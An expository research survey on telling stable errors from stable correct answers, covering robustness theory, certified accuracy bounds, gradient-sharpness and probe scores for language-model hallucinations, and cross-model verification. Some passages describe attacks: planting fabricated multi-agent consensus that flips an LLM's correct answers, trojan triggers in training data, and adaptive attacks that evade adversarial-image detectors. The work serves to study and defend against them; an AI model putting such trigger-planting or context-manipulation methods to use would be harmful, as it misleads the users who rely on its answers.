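Yang and colleagues prove that if pictures of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier classifies every picture correctly and keeps the same answer under any change smaller than $r$. This classifier outputs the class that contains the nearest possible picture. A picture changed by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer stays the same. With the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

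The measured distances are weaker evidence than they may seem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that pictures outside the dataset could be closer together. Two photographs also count as 0.2 apart if even one pixel value differs by 0.2, which is true of almost any two photographs, whatever they show. If someone shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, most pictures would still be far from every picture with a different label, even though the labels would have no pattern to learn.

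The proof also doesn't show that training can find the robust classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learning method finds a perfectly accurate one. The paper warns against concluding from this that a robust one can be learned. For example, suppose the sign of one faint input value always gives the class, and thirty strong yes-or-no values also determine it, but only through an arbitrary table with about a billion entries. A learner needs only a few examples to learn the faint signal, but would have to see nearly the whole table to learn the robust rule.

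Yang and colleagues' own experiments show how far training methods were from combining accuracy and robustness in 2020. The next table splits their CIFAR-10 results by whether an attack with changes of up to 0.031 succeeded. Dropout, in the last row, randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

| Training | Wrong | Right but fragile | Right and unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
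| Ordinary | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 16.5% | 40.0% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 15.5% | 35.9% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout | 15.3% | 32.4% | 52.3% |

Adversarial training more than halved the number of fragile correct answers but more than doubled the number of errors. Yang and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to poor generalisation. The adversarially trained network was right under attack on about 93% of its training pictures but only 43.5% of the test pictures. Dropout reduced this gap for TRADES, mainly by lowering accuracy under attack on the training pictures from 91% to 79%, while accuracy on the test pictures rose by less than four points. This supports the claim that training methods were partly responsible, but it doesn't show that better ones would remove the trade-off.

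Ilyas and colleagues give an example that is compatible with both views. Many classifiers can perfectly separate the two classes in the example. Ordinary training produces a fragile one, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Accuracy does not require fragility in this task, but a network trained in the ordinary way would still give correct answers that are fragile.

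### Inputs close to a true class border

Some correct answers are fragile because the input itself lies close to another class. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* that even a perfect classifier gives such answers, since some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the border between classes. In the example of the metal rods, a perfect classifier would change its answer at exactly 5.0 cm. If the lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10 cm, a test that allows changes of up to 0.5 cm will flag the 10% of rods between 4.5 and 5.5 cm, even though the classifier gets them all right.

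Giraudon and colleagues connect the radius to the difficulty of an input. For logistic regression with two classes, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, their formula for a correctly classified input is equivalent to

$$r=\frac{1}{\|\beta\|}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $\|\beta\|$ is the length of the list of weights. If $\|\beta\|$ is 10, an answer with a probability of 99% has a radius of 0.46 and one with a probability of 60% has a radius of 0.04. In this model, the radius is just confidence on a different scale, so it cannot reveal anything that confidence does not. Giraudon and colleagues argue that a similar relation holds approximately in deep networks. The CIFAR-10 pictures that their trained network found hardest were also difficult for people to recognise.

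They therefore suggest dividing each radius by a measure of how easy the input is before averaging. This makes comparisons between classifiers tested on different pictures fairer, but the measure uses the true label, so it does not help someone judge an unverified answer.

Zhang and Sun estimate how much overlap between classes limits certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that the answer is right and stable. They start from the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve:

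$$\beta=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\max_k p(k\mid x)\right].$$

If a picture has a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog, the best answer is "cat", which has a 30% chance of being wrong. The Bayes error is the average of this chance over all pictures. A stability requirement extends each picture's label to all its neighbours within the allowed distance, so labels conflict near the border between classes. Zhang and Sun treat this as blurring the distribution of each class and prove that blurring can never reduce the Bayes error. In a synthetic dataset called Chan, blurring raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%.

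By one calculation, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% for changes of up to 2/255. The best result cited alongside that limit, from 2023, was 62.84%. If the limit is right, even the best-trained classifier would fail to give certified correct answers for about a third of these pictures.

This limit conflicts with Yang and colleagues' claim that the classes are well separated. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed about more than a third of the pictures. But disagreement about a blurry picture does not show that a change of 2/255 would alter what it depicts. Human vision is also evidence against such a low limit. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that people classify images accurately and that small changes do not affect their answers.

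The calculation also depends on an estimate of how the pictures in each class are distributed. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known example and can create overlap between classes where none exists. This is a serious concern when each picture has 3,072 pixel values. Their result is more reliable for Moons, a synthetic dataset with two input values and a known distribution, where the limit was 85.72% and a trained network reached 84.24%.

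It makes sense to refer an ambiguous picture to a person even if the classifier happens to be right. But most photographs in these datasets clearly show one thing, so ambiguity cannot explain why nearly all of an ordinary network's correct answers are fragile.

### Language models under misleading context

A language model's correct answer can be stable under repeated sampling and still change when someone adds misleading text to the prompt. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples at a temperature of 0.7. Before each question, they added a made-up conversation in which several other AI agents gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union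 in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after the other agents named him.

Xu and colleagues suggest that an answer is more likely to withstand such pressure if the model also knows related facts. They built a set of 2,000 questions about facts that do not change, each with an average of about eight related questions. Some related questions ask about an attribute of the correct answer, such as a person's profession. Others ask what must follow if the answer is right, or have the model pick the correct person or thing from similar alternatives. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and at least two of three human experts had to approve each one.

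The neighbour-consistency score combines the results:

$$S=\hat p_0\left(\hat p_1\times\hat p_2\times\cdots\times\hat p_m\right)^{1/m}.$$

Here $\hat p_0$ is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and $\hat p_1$ to $\hat p_m$ are the shares for the $m$ related questions. Suppose the model always answers the main question correctly and gets four related questions right in 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of samples. The product of these four shares is 0.36, and the score is its fourth root, about 0.77. If the model never answered one of the related questions correctly, the score would be 0, however well it did on the others.

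To test the score, Xu and colleagues took questions that each model answered correctly in every sample and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. In some tests, other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about a person or thing similar to the right answer, such as Leibniz if the right answer was Newton. Other tests put false claims or distracting facts in text attributed to sources such as friends, blogs or academic papers. The table gives the percentage by which accuracy fell, excluding refusals.

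| Model | Other agents: low scores | Other agents: high scores | Cited sources: low scores | Cited sources: high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

Facts with high scores held up better in every comparison, but their accuracy still fell by 11% to 19%. Related knowledge may not be the only reason for the difference. Xu and colleagues had a language model rate the facts, and it generally rated those with high scores as better known and easier. Comparing equally well-known facts would show how much the related questions add.

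Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually helped. For Qwen3 30B, it reduced the fall on low-scoring facts from 28.8% to 16.0% when other agents applied the pressure. Reasoning before answering was less reliable, and for Qwen2.5 it increased the corresponding fall from 25.7% to 31.6%. The other agents' wrong answer was also much less persuasive when a single agent gave the right one.

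Xu and colleagues then tried to make newly learned facts more stable. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B had got wrong and trained it on many paraphrased questions and answers about them. They kept one copy of the resulting model fixed and trained another to give the same output probabilities when extra text came before the question. The extra text was either related to the fact or taken from ordinary web pages. Accuracy under misleading context averaged 60.6%, compared with 30.9% after paraphrase training alone. Without misleading context, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 93.0% compared with 92.4%. The new method used three times as many distinct training examples, which may account for some of the gain.

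The same training would presumably protect a wrong answer, because it teaches the model to ignore the added text whether or not that text is true. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use it to make false information resist correction. It could also turn fragile errors into stable ones if it were applied to claims that nobody had checked.

The pressure in these experiments also differs greatly from a typo or a tiny change to a pixel, because agreement among several agents is normally some evidence that an answer is right. The drop to 33.8% therefore does not mean that small edits to the same questions would cause a similar drop.

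Someone with an unverified answer cannot calculate Xu and colleagues' neighbour-consistency score, because the formula requires the correct answers to the main question and the related questions. The related questions are also based on the correct main answer. A user could write related questions about the model's own answer and check the replies against a reliable source, but Xu and colleagues did not test that version.

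The stress tests also included only answers that were initially correct. In the pilot, about two thirds of Qwen3-30B's most consistent correct answers failed under pressure, but the pilot did not measure how many of its self-consistent errors would have changed. If two thirds of those also changed, a change under pressure would not indicate whether the original answer was right. Running the same test on self-consistent errors would show whether they change more often than correct answers.

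## Separating stable errors from stable correct answers with the model alone

Once a user knows an answer is stable, they still have to decide whether it is right. Without a reference book, expert or second model to consult, they can only examine the model further, through its logits, robust radii, gradients and internal activations.

These quantities cannot prove that a stable answer is correct. The photograph that could show either a cat or the back of a dog might show a cat in one world and a dog in another, with the same training set in both. Training a network in exactly the same way in each world gives the same weights, so any score computed from the network and the photograph is also the same, although the answer "cat" is right in only one of the worlds.

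The argument extends to a whole test set. Suppose there are two classes, and a score finds the errors among a network's stable answers with an AUROC of 0.8. If the true labels of all those inputs were switched, the right answers would become wrong and the wrong ones right. Each answer would keep its score, but the AUROC would fall to 0.2.

A score can still separate stable errors from stable correct answers if the errors arise in a regular way that leaves a trace in the network. For example, a model might learn its errors from fewer training examples than its correct answers. Testing whether this is true requires labelled answers.

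### What would have to be true of the labels

An assumption about the true labels can make it possible to certify that a prediction is correct as well as stable. In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless (2025) study classifiers whose training data may include false examples planted by an attacker. They contrast a stability certificate, which shows that a limited number of planted examples could not have changed the prediction, with a correctness certificate, which shows that the prediction is right if stated assumptions hold.

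They build on a 2022 method by Balcan and colleagues that returns a prediction and a number $k$. The prediction is certain to be right if the true labelling belongs to a set of rules chosen in advance and the training set contains at most $k$ false examples. The method must abstain whenever two rules in the set fit the training data perfectly but disagree about the new input. With a very flexible set of rules, such a pair nearly always exists, as it did for the cat and the dog.

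Blum and Saless therefore rank the rules by how unnatural they are. One of their measures is $1/r$, where $r$ is the distance from the new input to the nearest point at which the rule changes its answer, so a rule that changes its answer very close to the input counts as unnatural. The learner outputs the label from the most natural rule that fits the data. It also reports how unnatural the true rule would have to be for that label to be wrong.

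In the metal rod example, a rod is long if it measures at least 5.0 cm. Suppose the nearest training rods measure 4.8 cm (short) and 7.2 cm (long), and all the training labels are correct. A rule that calls a 5.1 cm rod "long" must switch between 4.8 and 5.1 cm, which is within 0.3 cm of the rod. A rule that calls it "short" can switch as far away as 7.2 cm, a distance of 2.1 cm. The learner outputs "short", which would be right if the true class did not change within 0.3 cm of the rod, but it changes at 5.0 cm, so the answer is wrong.

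| Rod | Learner's answer | Right if the class does not change within | Actual distance to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 cm | short | 0.3 cm | 0.1 cm |
| 6.3 cm | long | 0.9 cm | 1.3 cm |

Both guarantees are valid, but the assumption holds only for the second rod. The first rod's guarantee fails, even though it requires less. If one training label might be false, the learner has to ignore the nearest rod of each class and use the next one, so it needs a stronger assumption.

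The distance $r$ concerns the true class, so the robust radius cannot replace it. Assuming a value for $r$ relies on knowledge of the task. The general method is also slow because it requires something close to retraining for each new input. Blum and Saless found faster algorithms only for some special cases.

Methods that work with ordinary networks rely on some pattern in how errors arise, rather than on a stated assumption of this kind, and they work only as far as that pattern holds.

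### When an answer is too stable

If an attacker has planted a fault in a network, very high stability can be a sign of error. In a trojan attack, the attacker adds training images that carry a small mark, called a trigger, and gives them all the same false label. The trained network behaves normally unless an image carries the trigger.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed this with MNIST digits in *STRIP*. They stamped a small square in the bottom right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training digits and relabelled all 600 as 7. The trained network got 98.86% of ordinary test digits right, about as many as a normal network, but it labelled 99.86% of stamped digits as 7.

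A test for the trigger blends the incoming image with many other images, measures how much the resulting labels vary by their entropy, and flags the image if the entropy is too low. When an ordinary 8 was blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the labels varied, but when an 8 stamped with the trigger was blended with the same four digits, the network answered 7 every time. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, the test missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones across three datasets. It uses only the network's outputs and a small collection of clean images.

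Unlike the usual perturbation, blending is not meant to preserve the right answer. An 8 under a strong image of a 3 is no longer clearly an 8, so a sound classifier should become less confident in that label. The test therefore checks for excessive invariance, the fault that Jacobsen and colleagues described, and it relies on outside knowledge of which changes should matter.

The method depends on a trigger that overrides everything else in the picture, and Gao and colleagues concentrate on triggers that work on any image. An ordinary stable error may have no cause that strong. The sand behind the cow on the beach leads the classifier to answer "camel", but a strong overlay of a ship would probably change that label, so the method would treat the photograph as normal.

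Adversarial images can also be too stable. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) relies on two properties of genuine photographs in ordinary networks. Random noise seldom changes their labels, but a search that follows the gradient changes them within a few steps. It is hard to make an adversarial image with both properties.

A simple attack stops soon after it crosses the decision boundary, so random noise easily disturbs the new label. In tests with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a standard network, ResNet-101, the effect of noise on the class probabilities completely separated these altered images from genuine ones. An attacker who knows about the noise test can search for an image that also withstands noise. After about 100 search steps, noise affected the altered images no more than genuine ones. But by then the search had pushed them deep into the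 wrong class, and moving them to another class took many more gradient steps than moving a genuine photograph. After 400 search steps, the middle 40% of the gradient step counts for the two groups hardly overlapped.

Yu and colleagues therefore reject an image if noise changes the output too much or if a gradient search takes too long to change the label. Against attackers who knew both tests and tried to pass them, the detector caught 49% of altered images in the worst case, while wrongly rejecting 20% of genuine ones. Earlier detectors caught none under the same conditions.

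Yan and Weng found that, for ordinary photographs, answers with larger radii were more often right. Among images that an attacker may have prepared, however, a very large distance to the boundary suggests tampering. This sign is unreliable, because the wrongly labelled images that Ghiasi and colleagues made for ImageNet mostly had smaller certified radii than genuine photographs.

Neither part of Yu and colleagues' detector addresses natural stable errors. In Jacobsen and colleagues' two-spheres example, the wrong answer and the right one were equally far from the boundary, so no threshold on that distance could separate them. The second part also requires a network whose answers are normally fragile, because in a network trained for stability, genuine photographs would presumably take many steps too.

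### Flat facts and sharp errors

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) look for a trace of how a language model learned an answer. They measure the loss on the model's own answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. This loss is low for any confident answer, but they expect it to change differently for right and wrong answers when the model's weights change.

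The hypothesis is that a fact that appeared in many training contexts is supported by many overlapping features, so the model would still produce it if its weights changed slightly. The loss on that fact would therefore be flat around the current weights. An error memorised from a few noisy examples would depend on more exact weight values, so the loss around them would be sharp.

A sharp loss could be detectable from the gradient before it noticeably lowers the confidence. Suppose one weight shifts by $w$, and the loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$ for one answer and $50w^2$ for another. After a shift of 0.01, the losses are 0.00005 and 0.005, so both answers keep a probability above 99%, but the slopes of the loss are 0.01 and 1.

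The Hessian, a table of second derivatives, describes this curvature when there are many weights. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the direction where it is greatest. Computing it for every answer would take too long, so Liew and colleagues use a substitute.

1. They generate an answer at a very low temperature, and a separate program picks out the main name in it, such as "Christopher Nolan" in an answer about who directed *Inception*. The loss counts only the tokens of that name.
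2. They compute $g$, the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights in the model's last layer block.
3. They add random noise to the embeddings of the question and compute the gradient again for the same answer, which gives $g'$.
4. They combine the two gradients into a score:

$$S=\|g\|\,\bigl(1-\cos(g,g')\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If $g$ has length 2 and the cosine is 0.9, the score is 0.2. If $g$ has length 20 and the cosine is 0.4, the score is 12, and the answer is much more suspect.

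To test the score on stable answers, they sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 1 and kept the questions whose answers mostly agreed in meaning. The table gives the AUROC for separating consistent errors from consistent correct answers. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The last column gives the best result among six other methods, including semantic entropy.

| Model | Questions | Gradient score | Semantic entropy | Best of six other methods |
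|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| Llama 2 7B | SQuAD | 0.737 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3 8B | SQuAD | 0.782 | 0.592 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.761 |

The gradient score came first in all six tests. Its lead over the next best method was about 0.12 on SQuAD but less than 0.03 on the other questions, and only 0.005 in the last row. Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not carry over to current models. The comparison also left out probes trained on labelled answers, which detected self-consistent errors best in tests by Tan and colleagues.

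Some of the selected answers were not fully stable. In the last row, the runner-up was discrete semantic entropy, which would have had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 if the samples had always agreed. Its AUROC was 0.761, so some samples must have disagreed. A test on answers with complete agreement would be harder and closer to what a user with a stable answer needs.

The results also depend on the rule for deciding which answers are wrong. Liew and colleagues compared each answer with a reference using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. On complete question sets, including answers that varied, the gradient score led in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they judged answers by shared words instead, it led in only six. They attribute the difference to correct answers phrased in other words. This is plausible, but people would have to check the answers to confirm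 it. Faulty references are a problem under either rule. One of their printed examples of a consistent error concerns the certificate that people often earn after graduating from high school. The model answered "GED", but the reference was "elementary school education certificate", so a correct answer might also have failed to match the reference.

### What the gradient score measures

The first factor, $\|g\|$, may partly measure the model's confidence. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit has size $1-p$, which is 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.20 at 80%. The gradient for the weights combines such slopes with other terms, so it tends to shrink as confidence rises. Five samples can easily agree at either level of confidence, so selecting answers by agreement does not remove the difference in confidence.

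The evidence on curvature has the same weakness. Liew and colleagues computed $\lambda_{\max}$ for 50 correct answers and 50 consistent errors from Llama 3 8B, all with a probability above 80%. They found that the average was 2.5 times as large for the errors and that $\lambda_{\max}$ correlated strongly with their score ($r=0.855$). But curvature also depends on confidence. In a simple two-class model it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a fall in $p$ from 95% to 86% multiplies it by 2.5. Both the difference and the correlation could therefore come partly from confidence.

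A measure based on the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.66 on the consistent answers, which counts against this explanation. But that measure included filler words, while the gradient score used only the main name. A fairer test would compare $S$ with the probability of the name alone and with each of the two factors alone, but Liew and colleagues do not report this.

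The mathematical argument does not quite fit the score either. It shows that the gradient for the noisy question can be large only if the curvature or the effect of the noise is large, but it assumes that the gradient for the original question is zero. If that were exactly true, $\|g\|$ would be zero and so would every score.

The argument also depends on the noise being small. At the default setting, the noise was about 8 times as large as the embeddings for Llama 2, 14 times for Llama 3 and 47 times for Mistral 7B, so the model can hardly have received the original question in usable form. Liew and colleagues take the method's success under such noise as a sign that sharpness extends far beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the weights. Alternatively, the noise may matter little, and the first factor may mostly determine the ranking.

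Their tests of different noise levels support each reading in part. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, the AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.81 while the noise setting rose a thousandfold. For Llama 2 on SQuAD, the noise level did matter. The AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80, although the accompanying text reports a variation of less than 2%. The default setting gave the lowest of the four values in four of the six tests, so the researchers did not choose it to make the method look better. They also tried adding a phrase to the prompt instead of noise. Their table gives "Please answer this:" exactly the same AUROC as noise, to four decimal places, in all six tests. This is so unlikely that one of the rows is probably a mistake.

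The hypothesis leaves out important cases. A model may have memorised a rare fact from one or two documents, which would make a correct answer look sharp. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that their method may flag such facts and argue that caution is welcome where mistakes have serious consequences. But a user who asks mostly about obscure people or places could get many false alarms.

Popular misconceptions present the opposite problem. If thousands of web pages repeat a misconception, the model was trained on it in as many contexts as a well-known fact, so the loss around it should be flat. Wang and colleagues' experiments with invented people also produced confident errors from a pattern that held across many training examples. Yet on the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70 for three models, which is better than guessing, although the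 hypothesis gives little reason to expect this. On two of the three models, however, asking the model about its own answer did almost as well.

There is also an older dispute over whether sharpness means anything on its own. Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum much sharper without changing any of the network's outputs. For example, a network with one ReLU unit might multiply a positive input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. Multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But if both weights start at 1, the input and target are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error, this rescaling raises $\lambda_{\max}$ from 2 to about 100.

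Liew and colleagues reply that they never rescale a model and only compare answers within one fixed model. This avoids comparisons between networks but does not fully answer the objection. Suppose one answer depends on the first unit in a network and another answer depends on the second. Rescaling only the first unit makes the first answer look sharper but does not affect the second, so the ranking of the answers can change while the outputs stay the same. Training does not rescale weights arbitrarily, and sharpness may still be informative in trained networks, but a user would need to check this empirically for each model.

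The score requires access to the weights and an answer that contains a recognisable name. Without the step that isolates the name, the AUROC for Llama 2 on Natural Questions fell from 0.70 to 0.61. The method took about twice as long as computing token probabilities.

### Probes trained to expect instability

In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a probe designed around stability and named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who developed a mathematical theory of stable motion. They divide a model's internal representations into three regions. In the first, the model has the relevant knowledge and stably gives the correct answer. In the second, it lacks that knowledge and stably responds that it doesn't know. Errors arise mainly in the third, an unstable border between the other two.

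This picture has no region for a stable error. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample gives a stable but wrong answer, with no indication that it lacks the right one.

The probe receives activations from three layers, written $h$, and a number $\delta$ for the size of a disturbance. It outputs a confidence $V(h,\delta)$ between 0 and 1. The disturbances are changes to the wording or random noise in the activations. One part of the training loss rewards the probe for correctly predicting whether an undisturbed answer is right. The other part is the average of

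$$\max\left(0,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\delta}\right),$$

which penalises the probe whenever its confidence rises with the size of the disturbance.

The penalty does not use the true label, so it trains the probe to lower its confidence under disturbance whether the answer is right or wrong. Because $\delta$ is one of the inputs, the probe can satisfy the penalty by lowering its output based on $\delta$ alone, without detecting anything about the answer's stability. Luan and colleagues show that the trained probe's average confidence falls smoothly as the disturbance grows, from 0.80 to 0.50 for one model. This confirms that the penalty worked, but it is not evidence that errors are less stable than correct answers.

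They report the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. Unlike with AUROC, the score for random guessing depends on how common the answers of interest are, so the two measures are not comparable. The new probe did better than an ordinary one in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the score rose from 78.8 to 86.5. The gains were much smaller elsewhere, and the average across all 16 combinations was 2.3 points. The paper's text gives an average improvement of 6.2%, which does not match its table.

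Stability may not have produced these gains. Removing the penalty lowered the result on TriviaQA by 3 to 5 points, depending on the model. But removing the disturbed examples from training lowered it by 4 points for Llama 3 and by less than 1 for Llama 2, and slightly raised it for the other two models. The penalty may therefore help mainly by keeping the probe from overfitting.

The probe also lost accuracy on unfamiliar questions. When Luan and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on two other question sets, it scored 5 to 21 points lower than probes trained on those sets. They did not test an ordinary probe this way, so the result does not show whether the penalty helps with unfamiliar questions. They also did not test self-consistent errors separately, so whether this probe loses accuracy on them, as ordinary probes do, is unknown.

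### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting deliberately altered inputs is closely tied to classifying them correctly, although detection might seem easier because a detector only has to refuse. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust around an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within $\epsilon$.

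Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that labels altered images correctly up to a distance of $\epsilon/2$.

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ for an input that it accepts, and output the label of that input.

The search must succeed, because the original image is within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one and the detector accepts it. The label must also be right, because any input the search finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image and therefore within $\epsilon$ of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

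The converse construction, a stability test, takes a classifier that is right everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of an image and rejects any input whose label changes somewhere within $\epsilon/2$ of that input. Suppose an attacker moves the image by up to $\epsilon$ and the result passes the test. The point halfway between the original and altered images is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that point correctly because it is close to the original, and gives the altered image the same label because the altered image passed, so the altered image's label is also right. Stability proves correctness here only because the classifier is assumed to be right everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of the original image.

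These constructions are usually impractical because they search every input within a given distance, which is not feasible for a neural network. An efficient detector therefore does not provide an efficient classifier, and detection could still be easier than classification when computing power is limited. Tramèr doubts that this matters much, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack also suggests this. The constructions need no extra training data. Whether unlimited computation would make robust classification easier is an open question.

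The result gives a quick check on claims about detectors. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data was right about 79% of the time under changes of up to 4/255. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, which would be a major advance. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best known. Such claims usually arose because researchers had tested a detector only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapt to it. Stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors.

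Certified methods fit the predicted relation closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at up to 8/255.

The theorem concerns altered inputs and does not limit how well a detector can find natural errors. But with two classes, a detector that found every natural error without false alarms would give a perfect classifier, because reversing each flagged answer would correct it. A score that ranks an error above a correct answer only three times out of four does not require perfect classification.

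## Checking stable answers against outside evidence

A score computed from one model cannot prove that the model's stable answer is right, so a reviewer needs information from another source. This can be a second model, a related question whose answer must be different, documents, calculations, experiments or labelled samples. Each requires different resources and can fail in different ways.

### A second model that reads the answer

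A second model is useful if it doesn't repeat the first model's stable errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. Llama may have given a different wrong answer, or several, on the rest, but comparing the two models' answers could still have raised a warning.

Their cross-model probe uses the second model, called the verifier, without asking it to answer the question.

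1. The first model, $\mathcal{M}$, answers the question. A probe trained on its activations gives the answer an error score $s^{\mathcal{M}}$.
2. The verifier, $\mathcal{V}$, reads the question and the first model's answer. A separate probe, trained on the verifier's activations, gives a second error score $s^{\mathcal{V}}$.
3. A weighted average combines the two scores:

$$s=(1-\lambda)\,s^{\mathcal{M}}+\lambda\,s^{\mathcal{V}}.$$

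The weight $\lambda$ is whichever value between 0 and 1 works best on held-out labelled answers. Suppose the first model's probe scores a stable error at only 0.2, but the verifier's probe scores it at 0.9. With $\lambda=0.85$, the combined score is 0.03 + 0.765, or about 0.8, so the answer now looks suspect.

The verifier was Qwen2.5 14B, except when that model gave the answers, in which case it was Llama 3.1 70B. The AUROC for self-consistent errors rose in all eight tests, by 0.015 to 0.082. When the researchers trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, the gains were 0.05 to 0.10. The smallest gain was for Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, from 0.825 to 0.840. Three of the four other verifiers that the researchers tried on the same test did better:

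| Verifier | Best $\lambda$ | AUROC, verifier's probe alone | AUROC, both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Tan and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different family. In this table, size matters more than family. Switching family at a similar size adds about 0.01, while moving from 3 billion parameters to 70 billion adds about 0.03. With a large verifier, the first model's activations add almost nothing. Much of the gain may therefore come from the verifier's greater knowledge, and a reviewer with access to a larger model might do better to have that model answer the questions instead.

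The probe adds only one pass through the verifier for each answer, but it requires access to both models' activations and a set of labelled answers for training.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid the need for labels by measuring how improbable the verifier finds the answer. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the verifier gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$, the cross-model perplexity is

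$$\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right).$$

A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10. If both probabilities were 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.1. In one example, Llama 3 8B gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigned that wrong year a low probability.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own token entropy. The advantage was greatest where the model's own uncertainty was no better than chance. For OLMo 7B, token entropy scored 0.50, while Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity scored 0.90. But on TriviaQA questions with a supporting text, Llama 3 8B's own perplexity scored 0.885, higher than the two verifiers tested (0.825 and 0.772). These tests included all errors, not just stable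 ones, and used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Whether the second model must be different or just better

In two further studies, it is also hard to separate the effect of a verifier's independence from the effect of its ability. *PROVE* (2026) tested a method for checking answers to questions about medical images. The method's AUROC was 0.821 when another model did the checking and 0.726 when models checked their own answers. But the outside checker was always GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 even on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from GPT-5.4 being a better checker.

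*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested model reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a model from another developer raised this to 56.7%. This mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, and a lightweight outside model did no better than the original one. Because the errors were planted rather than made by the writing model, the experiment may understate how much a model misses when it reviews its own stable errors.

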